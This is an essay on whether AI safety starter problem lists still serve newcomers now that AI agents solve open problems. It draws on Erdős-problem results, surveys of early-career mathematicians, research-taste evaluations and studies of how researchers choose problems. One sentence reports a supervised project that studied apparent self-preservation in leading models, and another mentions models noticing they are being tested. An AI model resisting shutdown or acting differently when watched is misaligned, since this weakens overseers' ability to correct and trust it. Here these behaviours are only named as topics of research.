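Most attempts still failed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* cites a database of AI attempts from early 2026 with success rates of 1–2%, mostly on easier problems. In May, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., 2026) reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 problems at a few hundred dollars per problem. The same month, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem from 1946.

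On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 problems from across mathematics, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. They very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total was about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, still far less than a researcher's annual salary.

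Bloom also helped Epoch AI, a research group, build a harder test. He chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none.

| Test (2026) | Problems tried | New results | Share |
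|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues, May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Bloom's selection | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI, October | About 4,000 | 372, including partial results | 9% |

The rows differ in difficulty and budget, so they can't be read as a trend. But a low success rate per attempt does little to keep a public problem unsolved, because anyone can try again with a better model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release.

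According to Willems in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, the database listed 1,221 problems on 17 October, of which 576 were resolved and 645 were open or unresolved. The resolved share had risen from 35.5% in Willems's first snapshot to 47.2%. These figures lag behind the mathematics, since five problems still counted as unresolved although the database already recorded a Lean solution for them.

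Famous problems have been solved as well. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI, or people relying heavily on it, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December. A mathematician at Anthropic working with internal Claude models solved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Choosing a harder problem therefore no longer keeps a newcomer ahead of AI. But mathematicians had already stated all of these problems, so the solutions provide no evidence about questions nobody has formulated yet.

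For a few months the Erdős list was an unusually good way into research. Before the unit distance announcement, hobbyists and undergraduates using public chatbots produced most of the new results, which surprised Bloom. Price, who had left college, would ask a chatbot for a solution, have a fresh copy check it, and repeat. He couldn't verify the final proofs, but Barreto helped find mathematicians who could, and both became co-authors with Tao on a paper about Problem 1196. Experts then began to leave. Noga Alon, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems, stopped trying because "there is no point anymore", and Tao stepped back from the community. A newcomer who posts there now may get a proof faster from a chatbot but is less likely to get objections from Tao.

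### What early-career mathematicians report

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, about 85% of them graduate students and the rest postdocs. Of the 266 who answered a question about their chance of staying in academic mathematics, 69.9% said it had fallen over the previous couple of months. The survey ran from 17 September to 8 October, and almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release. The researchers call it an informal temperature check. It spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to respond.

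The written answers are more relevant to problem lists. One respondent feared spending two months on a public conjecture only for AI to solve it in one attempt, and this fear had already put them off at least two projects. Another hesitated to work on anything except problems that they had thought of themselves and that weren't in the literature. A third thought it was no longer possible to mention open problems or future directions in a paper.

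If that attitude spreads, experienced researchers will keep their best ideas private, and public lists will get worse. AI safety has some protection, because organisations such as Apollo Research publish ideas partly in the hope that someone else will carry them out. These organisations lose nothing if an agent does it first, but a newcomer who has spent three weeks on the same idea loses out.

Another respondent argued for giving students suitable projects even when ChatGPT could do them. The respondent's first paper came from simple but tedious calculations that an older graduate student needed, and that student then mentored them throughout their PhD. An agent could now do the calculations, but then the older student would have less reason to meet the beginner. This loss matters more for project banks, where supervisors often get to know newcomers through small tasks, than for starter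 lists, which never provided that relationship.

### Agents on AI safety projects

AI systems already do some starter-sized interpretability work, including explaining neurons and solving auditing games. Barez and colleagues list automated interpretability as one of their six research orientations. Agents have also worked on larger questions. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes a study in which agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, where a weaker model helps train a stronger one.

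These examples don't show what share of a starter list an agent could finish. Someone could measure this by giving an agent all 64 A-rated problems in the Coda table and asking interpretability researchers to grade the write-ups without knowing who or what produced them. At $300 per problem, as in Bloom's test, the computing would cost $19,200, but the grading would probably be harder to arrange.

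Choosing what to try next is one of the main things a mentor helps with during exploration, and AI has become good at it on some tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight open-ended problems from AI research and development. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so differences in programming ability didn't affect the comparison. Each run ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip, or 120 hours on the clock. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with 24 human experts, taking the best human attempt on each problem. If C(s) is the experimental computing needed to reach a score s, their measure is

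multiplier = C_expert(s) / C_model(s)

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half as much computing as the best expert. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be modest or very large. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Final scores have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn fixed the research problem in advance, as a starter list does, so they didn't test whether models can choose a good one. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer in *TASTE* by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and comparing the answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With so few pairs, the margin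 of error is about ten percentage points, so the model may have done barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which the researchers agreed strongly, and close calls might be harder.

The two results are compatible. Jaffe and Sherburn's models had a fixed problem and a score to improve, while Baig and colleagues' models had to judge which of two proposals was better. Both tests compared AI with experienced researchers, so neither shows that newcomers do better than agents. Together, the results suggest that AI is weaker at judging which questions are worth pursuing than at choosing experiments. The author of a problem list has already made part of that judgement for the reader.

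### What a finished problem is worth

As a contribution, a solution is worth little more than the cost of having an agent produce it and then checking it. For an A-rated problem with a clear test, that cost may soon be less than a day's wages. Checking costs much more when no tool like Lean can verify the answer, so a careful person can still contribute by discovering that an agent's convincing explanation is wrong.

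The same problem keeps most of its value as practice if the newcomer does the work. Some of the surveyed mathematicians found it difficult to do the work themselves. One said that each time they let AI digest a paper for them, understanding the next one alone became harder. Another got stuck less often with AI suggestions but missed obvious observations, because after five ideas it was hard to keep looking for a sixth. A newcomer could write down a hypothesis and design the first experiment before asking an agent to do the same, then compare the two attempts. Newcomers could also make this kind of comparison using notebooks from Barez and colleagues that reproduce key interpretability findings.

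Finished work loses the most value as proof of skill. Suppose one in five applicants has the skill an employer wants, a share a of those people can produce a good write-up, and a share b of the others can too. The chance that an applicant with a good write-up has the skill is

0.2a / (0.2a + 0.8b)

If a is 50% and b is 5%, the chance is 71%. If agents raise these to 90% and 60%, the chance falls to 27%. These percentages are invented, but in general a write-up loses its value as evidence when unskilled people can produce one almost as easily as skilled people. Employers who already learned more from a trusted colleague's endorsement than from publications then have even more reason to rely on references, which someone working alone from a list doesn't have.

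Mentors can test judgement instead. For its summer 2026 round, MATS let research streams use an exercise in which applicants evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that about 394 of some 600 applicants at that stage took it. One possible result is "Cheated", for people who misused AI tools, so AI misuse is still a problem when testing judgement. MATS may have had reasons other than AI for using the exercise.

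### Obsolete lists or more ambitious ones

Lists for beginners may give way to lists for agents. The website Left to Solve offers 57,410 open mathematical problems, 1,939 of them already stated in Lean. A visitor copies one line into an agent, which picks a problem and submits a proof for a program to check. The site also keeps a "graveyard" of returned attempts with the reasons they were returned, a record of failure that the trackers for Nanda's list never had. A safety organisation with a few dozen well-specified ideas could set up a similar list for agents over a weekend. It would then have little reason to polish those ideas for newcomers, who would be left with the vague problems that a person without a supervisor is least able to handle.

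The other possibility is that newcomers start with harder problems. Nanda's C rating meant perhaps two or three months of an intern's time, and much of that time went on code. If an agent does a share f of the work s times faster, the project takes

(1 − f) + f/s

of its original time. Take a ten-week project that is 70% coding and running experiments. If an agent makes that part ten times faster, the project takes 3.7 weeks, about the length of a B. A newcomer interested in lottery tickets could have an agent run the deletion experiment in entry 5.11, with random deletions as a control, on several models.

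Choosing questions and judging results would then take three of those 3.7 weeks, instead of three of ten. Beginners are worst at these tasks. In mathematics, Lean and willing experts checked what Price couldn't, but Bloom also receives AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read. An ambitious interpretability project could easily end the same way, with dozens of graphs and an explanation the newcomer can't defend.

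The case for harder starter problems is therefore strongest when an entry includes a way to catch a wrong answer. Apollo's proposal to rewrite a tiny language model's rules as Python code already includes such a check. For entry 3.28, the list's author could add the random-deletion control and specify a result that would count against the hypothesis. That takes more work than writing "Explore the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis", but an agent can help with it too.

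## Whether working from a list teaches problem selection

Choosing problems matters more when AI agents do the coding, but someone working from a starter list does little of the choosing. Some experienced researchers think beginners should put off choosing their own problems, while others worry that people who wait never learn how.

### The case for skipping selection at first

In his September 2025 guide for newcomers, Nanda sorts research skills by how soon people find out whether they did well.

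| Time until feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing and debugging code, interpreting a single experiment |
| Days | Understanding the concepts, exploring without getting stuck, writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment, knowing when to change direction, recognising a bad idea without trying it |
| Months | Coming up with good ideas |

Problem selection falls in the last two rows because it involves both judging ideas and coming up with them. Nanda tells beginners who seem to need a slow skill at the start to "find a way to cheat", for example by extending a published paper or getting an idea from a mentor. Taking a problem from a list serves the same purpose.

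In *My research process*, Nanda compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network in training, whose predictions are poor at first and improve with data. Beginners get little data on whether they chose good problems, so Nanda considers it normal for them to rely on mentors or established research directions while they learn the skills that come faster.

The guide recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. Four working weeks would fit between 4 and 20 of these projects. Beginners needn't worry about the quality of their ideas or write anything up, but they should spend at least an hour after each project reviewing what worked and what they would do differently. If they learn nothing in two hours, they should try another approach, and they can drop the problem after two or three dead ends.

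Beginners then work in sprints of one to two weeks, and should switch projects after each sprint unless the current one is going very well. Nanda waits until this stage to ask them to practise having ideas. They set aside at least an hour, write down 20 or more ideas, and score each one out of ten. For the best few, they ask what success would look like and how surprised they would be if a month's work turned up nothing interesting. They also check what skills and computing power the project needs, and how it compares with earlier work.

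Nanda's sequence therefore postpones idea generation by about two months. A reader could spend far longer on his 2022 list, since the 64 problems rated A would take nearly two and a half years at two weeks each.

In the rough note *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, also warns against trying to pick the perfect problem before getting any practical experience. He suggests helping with someone else's project or doing short projects of one's own. This experience also makes people better at choosing problems, because someone who has never trained a network can't easily tell whether an idea would take a week or a year.

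Nanda's advice draws on supervising about 50 people, who could rely on his judgement while they developed their own. He told 80,000 Hours that people without a mentor can make small improvements to existing papers or try random ideas, as long as they are willing to abandon these projects. They can get started this way, but nobody corrects their choice of problem.

### What readers can learn from an expert's choices

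A list might also teach problem selection by example. In *My research process*, Nanda writes that research taste includes quick intuition, a conceptual framework that supports or overrides it, and a sense of which questions matter to the field. The motivation sections of his 2022 list convey some of the framework, and the stars show his intuition about individual problems.

Lists have one advantage over papers for teaching problem selection. Nanda recommends predicting a paper's methods and results before reading them, but warns that published papers are a biased sample, since successes are easier to publish. A list's author chooses problems before anyone knows how they will turn out, so readers can study a researcher's judgement under the same uncertainty they will face.

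Readers of a problem list see only the problems its author kept. Suppose one reader concludes that Nanda likes problems with checkable answers, and another that he likes problems for which code already exists. Problem 2.18, which reuses Redwood's code to look for a known circuit, fits both theories. So does problem 3.5, on the minimum or maximum of two integers. To find out who is right, they would need to see an idea he rejected, such as a checkable problem that required a month of new programming.

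Unstarred entries help a little, but Nanda still thought they were good enough to publish. He also doesn't explain individual stars, so a reader often can't tell whether he starred a problem because the answer matters or because he was curious. A mentor could explain why one project is better than another. One of Nanda's most effective ways of learning from people is to repeat their argument in his own words and ask what he has missed, which only works if they can answer.

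List authors could fix part of this with little effort by publishing a dozen rejected ideas, with a sentence on what is wrong with each. In BlueDot's list of project ideas for its AI alignment course, some entries similarly include a note on why the idea might not be a good one.

### Dependence on the author of the list

A newcomer who always works on problems chosen by others may become good at solving them without learning to find new ones. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that AI safety still needs people who can set new research agendas, and that a PhD is often a better place to learn this than a company because students have more freedom. Some people he respects recommend a PhD partly because students have to work out a direction alone.

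Some researchers would give beginners that freedom from the start. In responses Olah collected, Sergey Gorbunov advised graduate students not to listen to their advisers, because graduate school is the one place where they can fail as often as they need to. Christian Szegedy recalled that most of his research errors came from heeding criticism from mentors he respected. Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's comment but warned of survivorship bias, since people whose unpopular ideas failed are less likely to be giving advice. He also suspected that many PhD students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start, while others would thrive.

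Nanda answers that beginners should start choosing their own problems later, once they can carry out a project. This is convincing if they do eventually start choosing. A supervisor can tell a student after two projects that the next idea has to be their own, but someone working alone has to decide when to stop using the list. A list's author could encourage that step by ending each category with an instruction to propose a new problem after finishing one or two.

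If hundreds of newcomers use the same list, they may inherit the same blind spots. Olah thinks collaborators and advisers strongly influence a researcher's taste. He recommends asking how one's community has been wrong over the last few years, then stating the strongest version of a rival group's view. Readers of Nanda's list are unusually well placed to do this, because Nanda later turned against several kinds of problem on it.

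Programmes with supervisors have this problem too. MATS gives its mentors the final say on which projects they offer, so its fellows also inherit somebody's taste. But it has many mentors with different agendas, and a fellow can argue with their own mentor. Someone working from lists can get some of that variety by using several. Marius Hobbhahn's evaluations list is a reasonable second choice because many specialists contributed to it.

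### Tractable problems and important ones

A third objection is that lists favour tractable problems over important ones, a bias Nanda acknowledged in his own list. This risk is called the streetlight effect, after the story of someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where they can see.

Stephen Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, criticises much of the field for "streetlight interpretability", meaning projects that often use cherry-picked models and tasks. He had set two challenges in 2023 to see what would happen when researchers couldn't choose a convenient problem. For each, he trained a small network on labels produced by a secret rule, and contestants had to recover the rule from the network. Hobbhahn and Stefan Heimersheim solved both.

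The first network classified images of handwritten digits. It gave one label to images that were either very similar to a hidden picture or very different from it, and another label to those in between. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network had learned detectors and "anti-detectors" for the hidden picture, and they recovered the rule.

The second network sorted pairs of numbers into two groups. They explained how it worked but argued that nobody could feasibly recover the sorting rule from it, because it seemed to classify each pair by its similarity to pairs in its training data. Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk". He concluded that cherry-picked problems may give researchers the false impression that networks contain neat programs that can be found. A newcomer who works only on problems selected for having clear answers could easily get the same impression.

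One reader defended toy problems in the comments, arguing that more people can work on them, that they are easier to repeat, and that they isolate one difficulty at a time. The reader added that researchers can discard any solution that fails on larger models. Casper replied that toy problems, cherry-picking and methods that don't scale had helped to make interpretability research relatively unproductive. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field against several objections but also urges researchers to analyse problems that really matter, not only toy problems that illustrate their methods.

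Casper's argument is stronger as a criticism of what a field produces than of how a beginner spends two weeks. His own challenges were also toy problems, and several other people who contacted him had got stuck on them. A newcomer without a supervisor would have had nobody to ask for help. The danger for beginners is more that they may get used to asking whether they can solve a problem before asking whether the answer would matter.

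Newcomers have less need to compromise than in 2022. Nanda's guide points out that people can now directly study safety-relevant behaviour in current models, such as noticing that they are being tested. In one project he supervised, simple prompting experiments were enough to investigate apparent self-preservation in leading models.

*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023) goes further and asks the programme, now called MATS, to teach research strategy directly. The letter argues that university students are supposed to absorb good research methods from their advisers over several years, and that a programme lasting a few months doesn't have time for that. It therefore proposes seminars on the philosophy, methods and strategy of science. It also objects to doing interpretability by hand on "random" problems simply because someone will have to solve them eventually, and argues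 that researchers should choose experiments that test a prediction of a particular theory of how networks work.

By that standard, a newcomer taking on the GPT-Neo problem, 2.22, might start with a theory that models of the same size trained on similar text learn the same circuits, then use GPT-Neo to test it. The experiments would be much the same, but a negative result would be more informative because it would count against the theory.

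One critic of the letter replied that engineering experience teaches people to think concretely, and that fast experiments make it harder to stay wrong. Someone who directed MATS answered that it had already run several workshops on research strategy, offered fellows individual help with it, and planned workshops on originality. The letter's author was pleased to hear that MATS was doing most of what the letter suggested.

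Another reader defended simple problems as practice. Someone replied that this assumes such problems are easier than experiments that test a theory, but didn't know whether anyone had checked. If both turned out to be equally easy, list authors would have little reason to offer problems without a theory to test.

### Time set aside for choosing

BlueDot tries to combine both approaches. It encourages participants to find their own project, because trying to do so is good practice in thinking through and prioritising AI safety work. It also supplies a list of ideas and invites participants to adapt them to their skills and interests. For mechanistic interpretability, it refers them to Nanda's 2022 list.

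This is a sensible compromise, since even an unsuccessful search gives participants some practice and the list ensures they still have a project. Adapting an entry also gives them a little practice in selection. But the participants who find choosing hardest are probably the quickest to turn to the list, and BlueDot doesn't report how many participants use it. A course could require everyone to write down three ideas of their own before opening the list.

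Two biologists have argued for spending much more time choosing problems. In *How to Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (2009), Uri Alon describes a rule in his laboratory that new students and postdocs spend their first three months reading, discussing and planning before they commit to a problem. In *Problem Choice and Decision Trees in Science and Engineering* (2024), Michael Fischbach observes that researchers often spend days choosing a problem and years solving it. He offers prompts for generating ideas and guidelines for judging their likely impact and chance of success, so that people can practise choosing as a skill.

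Both arguments come from experience in another field, where projects take longer and students have supervisors. They conflict less with Nanda's advice than they seem to. Three months is 5% of a five-year project, and the same share of a two-week project is half a working day. Alon also recommends easier problems for beginners. A newcomer could follow all three by choosing quickly at first and spending more time on the decision as projects get longer.

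### A ranking exercise

A newcomer can use a list to practise selection by ranking ten entries before looking at the author's preferences. Nanda's stars are an obvious choice for comparison, but he starred about 80% of the problems in his post on circuits in real language models, so a reader who liked everything there would agree with him on most of them.

The doubts in BlueDot's list are more useful. In the illustration below, a newcomer ranks ten ideas from the list, five that come with doubts and five that don't. Someone else first copies them out in random order without the doubts. The newcomer writes a reason for each rank, then looks at the original list. The ranks and reasons are invented.

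| Rank | Project idea | Newcomer's reason | Doubt in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out why Claude 3 claimed to be conscious, then reproduce and fix this in another model | Strange and exciting | The answer may be boring |
| 2 | Train a model to flatter users less in one way, then test other kinds of flattery | Easy to measure | None |
| 3 | Repeat a result from Anthropic on an open model | Has a known answer | None |
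| 4 | Let AI debaters use the internet to persuade non-experts | Close to real use | None |
| 5 | Study whether fixing misbehaviour case by case could end in catastrophe | The most important question | Newcomers usually do better with action than strategy |
| 6 | Build a safety method proposed in 2020 | May take too long | None |
| 7 | Improve weak-to-strong training with an idea from classroom teaching | The comparison seems forced | Humans and machines learn very differently |
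| 8 | Write a technical standard for identifying AI agents | No relevant experience | None |
| 9 | Test a model using one's own professional knowledge | Too vague | Needs to be more concrete |
| 10 | Plan how to explain one point about AI safety to one audience | Hard to know if it worked | Difficult without communications experience |

The newcomer put three of the five doubtful ideas in the bottom half. A random ranking would do at least that well half the time, because 126 of the 252 ways to choose five ideas out of ten include three or more of the doubtful ones. Even four out of five would happen by luck about 10% of the time, so one round is far too little to measure anyone's taste.

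The reasons are more informative. For ideas 7 and 9, the newcomer noticed much the same weakness as BlueDot. They disagree most about idea 1, where BlueDot warns that the explanation may simply be that the model's training didn't cover such conversations. The newcomer can learn from this warning to ask of any project what the dullest plausible answer would be and whether anyone would want to read it. The doubt about idea 5 concerns the person doing the project, so a newcomer with a policy background might reasonably ignore it.

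The last step is to write an eleventh entry. Suppose the newcomer speaks Spanish and has read BlueDot's remark that people have tested models much less in languages other than English. They could ask whether training a model in English to flatter users less also reduces flattery in Spanish. They would write 200 prompts in which a user states a wrong opinion, translate them, and count how often an open model agrees before and after the training. They would stop after two weeks. Even the dullest result, that the training works equally well in both languages, would be useful to anyone releasing a model in Spanish.

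Writing the entry also exposes a weakness in the plan. The newcomer has to compare two changes, so the result depends on four measured rates. If each rate is near 50% and the errors are independent, the 95% margin on the difference between the changes is about

1.96 × √(4 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points. The newcomer could easily miss a smaller difference between the languages. They can write more prompts or decide in advance that only a large difference would be interesting.

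Newcomers still have no feedback on whether the eleventh entry is any good. The doubts in the list are one organisation's opinions from the time of Llama 2 and Claude 3, and agreeing with those doubts doesn't mean the other five projects would have succeeded. Olah recommends asking a mentor to score a set of ideas from 1 to 10 and discussing the disagreements, which gives feedback in an hour instead of months. A newcomer without a mentor could email a related paper's first author for an opinion on one or two ideas.

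Olah also suggests watching what happens when other people try an idea you have had. A newcomer could write down a prediction for each of the ten projects and search for results six months later. Some results are already available. For example, before reading Lewis Smith's post on dropout, a reader could look at problem 4.1, write down what result they expect and how interesting it would be, then compare that with the post. Smith's own prediction was wrong, so a wrong guess is no reason to be discouraged.

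## What studies of assigned and self-chosen research problems show

No published study appears to compare newcomers to AI safety who took a problem from a list with newcomers who chose their own. The nearest evidence comes from studies of doctoral students, undergraduates, art students, and paid researchers who carried out other people's ideas. All of them had something a self-taught newcomer lacks, such as a supervisor, a teacher, years of training or a wage, so their results can suggest what to expect from a list but can't show how well one works.

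### Freedom during a PhD and later careers

Shibayama (2019), in *Sustainable development of science and scientists*, studied 162 professors in Japanese life science laboratories and 791 of their PhD students. Students with more autonomy performed worse in the short term and better in the long term. Professors bear the early losses but generally don't benefit from the later gains, so they have a reason to keep control.

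Someone who publishes a problem list doesn't have this conflict, because a stranger's slow progress doesn't affect them. But the newcomer still faces the trade-off. A newcomer who needs a finished project for an application next month has good reason to take a ready-made problem, even if finding their own would teach them more.

A later study of Japanese life scientists, *Early career training and development of academic independence*, splits autonomy into five tasks: setting the subject, forming a hypothesis, planning an experiment, performing it and writing the paper. In 2018, a group of 188 scientists who supervised students rated how much responsibility (none, minor or major) they had held for each task during their own PhDs. Of these, 46% recalled major responsibility for setting the subject.

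Scientists who had major responsibility for the subject, the hypothesis and the writing were 37% more likely to have become associate professors than those who had none, and 8.2% more likely to have become full professors. Responsibility for planning and performing experiments had no significant association with rank. Able students might both receive more freedom and be promoted faster, so the analysis adjusts for what each person had published before the PhD. This adjustment helps but is incomplete, because a professor can see talent that isn't reflected in a publication count.

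The results for originality were different. The researchers measured it by whether a scientist had recently published at least one paper that combined earlier work in a new way. Responsibility for choosing the subject didn't predict this, but having worked on an unconventional topic did. A topic counted as unconventional if it was up to date, used unorthodox methods or crossed disciplines. Scientists who had worked on one during their PhD were 67% more likely to produce original papers later, and a professor could well have assigned the topic. If the same holds elsewhere, a newcomer may gain more originality from an unconventional problem on somebody else's list than from a conventional one they thought of themselves.

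The sample leaves out the people who matter most for judging the risk of early freedom. The researchers started with 1,697 PhD graduates, excluded 151 who weren't Japanese, and found only 587 of the rest in academic jobs. Of those 587, 270 replied to the survey. A student who received complete freedom, made no progress and left science couldn't appear in the results, and a beginner without a supervisor could easily have the same experience. The respondents were also recalling PhDs finished 7 to 23 years earlier, and successful people may remember more independence than they had.

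Staying with a first topic seems to help up to a point. The University of Tokyo's *A research paper from Prof. Sotaro Shibayama's group* describes a study that followed the publications of 270 life scientists for 15 years after their PhDs. The novelty of their work rose with the time they had spent on their first topic, then fell when they had stayed too long. This suggests that someone who finds a good area should spend longer there than one small project requires. It isn't evidence against dropping a listed problem after two weeks, because a PhD topic takes years.

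### Choice in undergraduate research courses

Some university biology courses replace set laboratory exercises with real research, and they differ in how much students choose. In *Implementing Course‐Based Undergraduate Research Experiences in Microscopy Education*, students pick from a limited set of projects that the teachers have sorted into low, medium and high risk. In *Foundations of form and function*, pairs of students submit three hypotheses with experimental designs, without a list of questions to work from, and pick one after getting the instructor's feedback. *Combining Microbial Culturing With Mathematical Modeling* describes a course at the University of California, Davis, in which students choose their own samples and growth media and decide how to revise their models.

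A teacher could isolate the effect of choice by giving half of a class a question, letting the other half find their own, and keeping everything else the same. Course evaluations tend to compare much broader changes. For example, *An introductory biology research-rich laboratory course shows improvements in students' research skills* compares research-based sections of a course with traditional ones over two semesters. Students in the research-based sections gained more confidence in five skills, including developing their own scientific question and designing an experimental protocol. They also did better on several measures of experimental design and statistical analysis, and many named designing their own experiments as the most interesting part of the course. But the sections differed in much more than who chose the question, so choice may explain only a little of the gain.

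Students can also gain something from research that starts with somebody else's ideas. *Assessment of Course-Based Research Modules Based on Faculty Research in Introductory Biology* reports surveys of about 450 students at Emory University before and after a semester of modules that grew out of their teachers' own research. The effect sizes match the usual formula for comparing the same people twice,

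d = t / √n

where t is the test statistic and n the number of students. For confidence in doing science, this gives 7.48 / √450, or about 0.35. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 64% of students would have gained confidence and 36% would have lost some.

| Attitude | Students | Effect size | Share gaining, on a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in doing science | 450 | 0.352 | 64% |
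| Seeing oneself as a scientist | 448 | 0.255 | 60% |
| Sharing the values of scientists | 444 | 0.109 | 54% |

These gains are small, and students might have made some of them in any semester of biology. The three attitudes are treated as measures of persistence in the evaluation, but they are survey answers and don't show who stayed in science. Students also reported a fairly strong sense of owning their projects. They answered the ownership questions only at the end, so their answers don't show whether the course created that feeling.

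All these students had a teacher, classmates and equipment, but most newcomers with a list have none of these. The Davis students are a closer match in one respect, because their course was an elective that satisfied no major's requirements and so probably attracted motivated people, as a public list does.

A newcomer could easily copy the routine from *Foundations of form and function* by writing three short proposals and asking one experienced person which to pursue.

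### Exploring before settling on a problem

In the 1960s the psychologists Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Jacob Getzels gave 31 art students a task that resembles choosing from a list. Each student worked alone in a studio with 27 objects on a table, including a bunch of grapes, an antique book and a gear shift. The students moved the objects they wanted to a second table, arranged them and drew, with no time limit. An observer recorded how each student worked, and five artists and critics rated the drawings without knowing who had made them. Csikszentmihalyi (2014), in *The Systems Model of Creativity*, reprints the 1971 paper on the experiment.

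The researchers wanted to know whether students who treated the task as a problem they still had to discover would make more original drawings. They scored six kinds of behaviour, three before the student began to draw and three after. The table shows how each correlated with the judges' ratings.

| Behaviour | Originality | Craftsmanship |
|---|---|---|
| Before drawing: handling more of the objects | 0.52 | 0.16 |
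| Before drawing: choosing unusual objects | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Before drawing: examining and experimenting with objects | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| While drawing: reaching the final structure late | 0.08 | −0.18 |
| While drawing: changing paper, medium or arrangement | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| While drawing: departing from the arrangement on the table | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The combined score for the first three behaviours correlated at 0.54 with originality and 0.28 with craftsmanship. With 31 students, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 0.23 to 0.75, so the association could be modest or strong. The weaker correlation with craftsmanship suggests that finding something worth drawing and drawing it well are partly separate abilities. If research is similar, solving twenty problems from a list could make somebody a good experimenter without teaching them much about how to choose problems.

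The experiment supports looking around before starting much more strongly than the popular lesson of keeping a project's direction open for as long as possible. In the introduction to the 2014 volume, Csikszentmihalyi writes that experts preferred drawings whose final form bore no resemblance to how they began. But the original paper's closest measure of this, how late the final structure appeared, had almost no relationship with originality (0.08) or overall value (0.09).

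The study doesn't show that exploring causes originality. Everyone chose their own composition, so there was no group with an assigned one, and students who were already original may have been more curious about the objects. The students in the study were also in at least their third year at a leading art school and had learned to draw long before.

Sawyer reports in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* that the researchers traced 27 of the students five years after graduation. Of the 11 who had explored least, eight had left art altogether, while those who had explored more were far more successful. Sawyer was Csikszentmihalyi's doctoral student and greatly admires the study, so he may not be impartial, but leaving a profession is at least a fairly objective outcome.

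Csikszentmihalyi reports that 18 years after graduation, some of the most promising students were selling real estate or remodelling houses. Women at the school had outscored men on the creativity tests and in their teachers' ratings of promise, but none of the women was known professionally as an artist, while at least half a dozen of the men were becoming established. The drawing experiment itself included only men. Early skill in finding problems wasn't enough for a career, and a newcomer to AI safety also depends on funding, contacts and employers' opinions.

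The easiest lesson to apply for someone with a list is to examine several entries before committing to one. Handling the objects resembles running an entry's starting code more than rereading its text. A newcomer could spend an hour on each of four problems, loading the model and looking at a few outputs, before choosing one. The evidence for this approach is thin, but trying it takes only an afternoon.

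### Judging ideas from their descriptions

Readers of a list have to judge ideas before anyone has tried them, and experienced researchers are poor at this. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had people carry out 43 language-model research ideas that reviewers had already scored. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting models, and six were about safety.

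The 43 participants picked topics they knew, and Si and colleagues assigned each a random idea within those topics. Participants didn't know who or what had written the idea, and they could change the details of the experiments but not the central method. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and submitted their code and a four-page paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the results from 1 to 10.

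| Average score | Expert ideas, before | Expert ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI system's ideas scored higher than the experts' ideas before people tried them, but afterward the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four measures. They ended up slightly lower on all four, but with so few projects, that final difference could be chance.

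Reviewers of the written ideas had often assumed that the method would work. Reviewers who saw the experiments noticed missing comparisons with simpler methods, heavy computing requirements and results that barely beat the alternatives. Six of the AI system's ideas had included evaluations by people, such as native speakers of various languages, but participants replaced these with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six projects didn't change the conclusion.

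Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the comparison between experts and AI is out of date. The results for the experts' own ideas are more lasting. Their average scores barely changed on three of the four measures, so reviewers weren't too optimistic about them as a group. But an idea's overall score beforehand had a correlation of only 0.158 with its score afterwards, which means it accounts for about 2.5% of the variation. With 19 ideas, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.57, so reviewers may have had some ability to predict which ideas would score well, but these results don't clearly show it.

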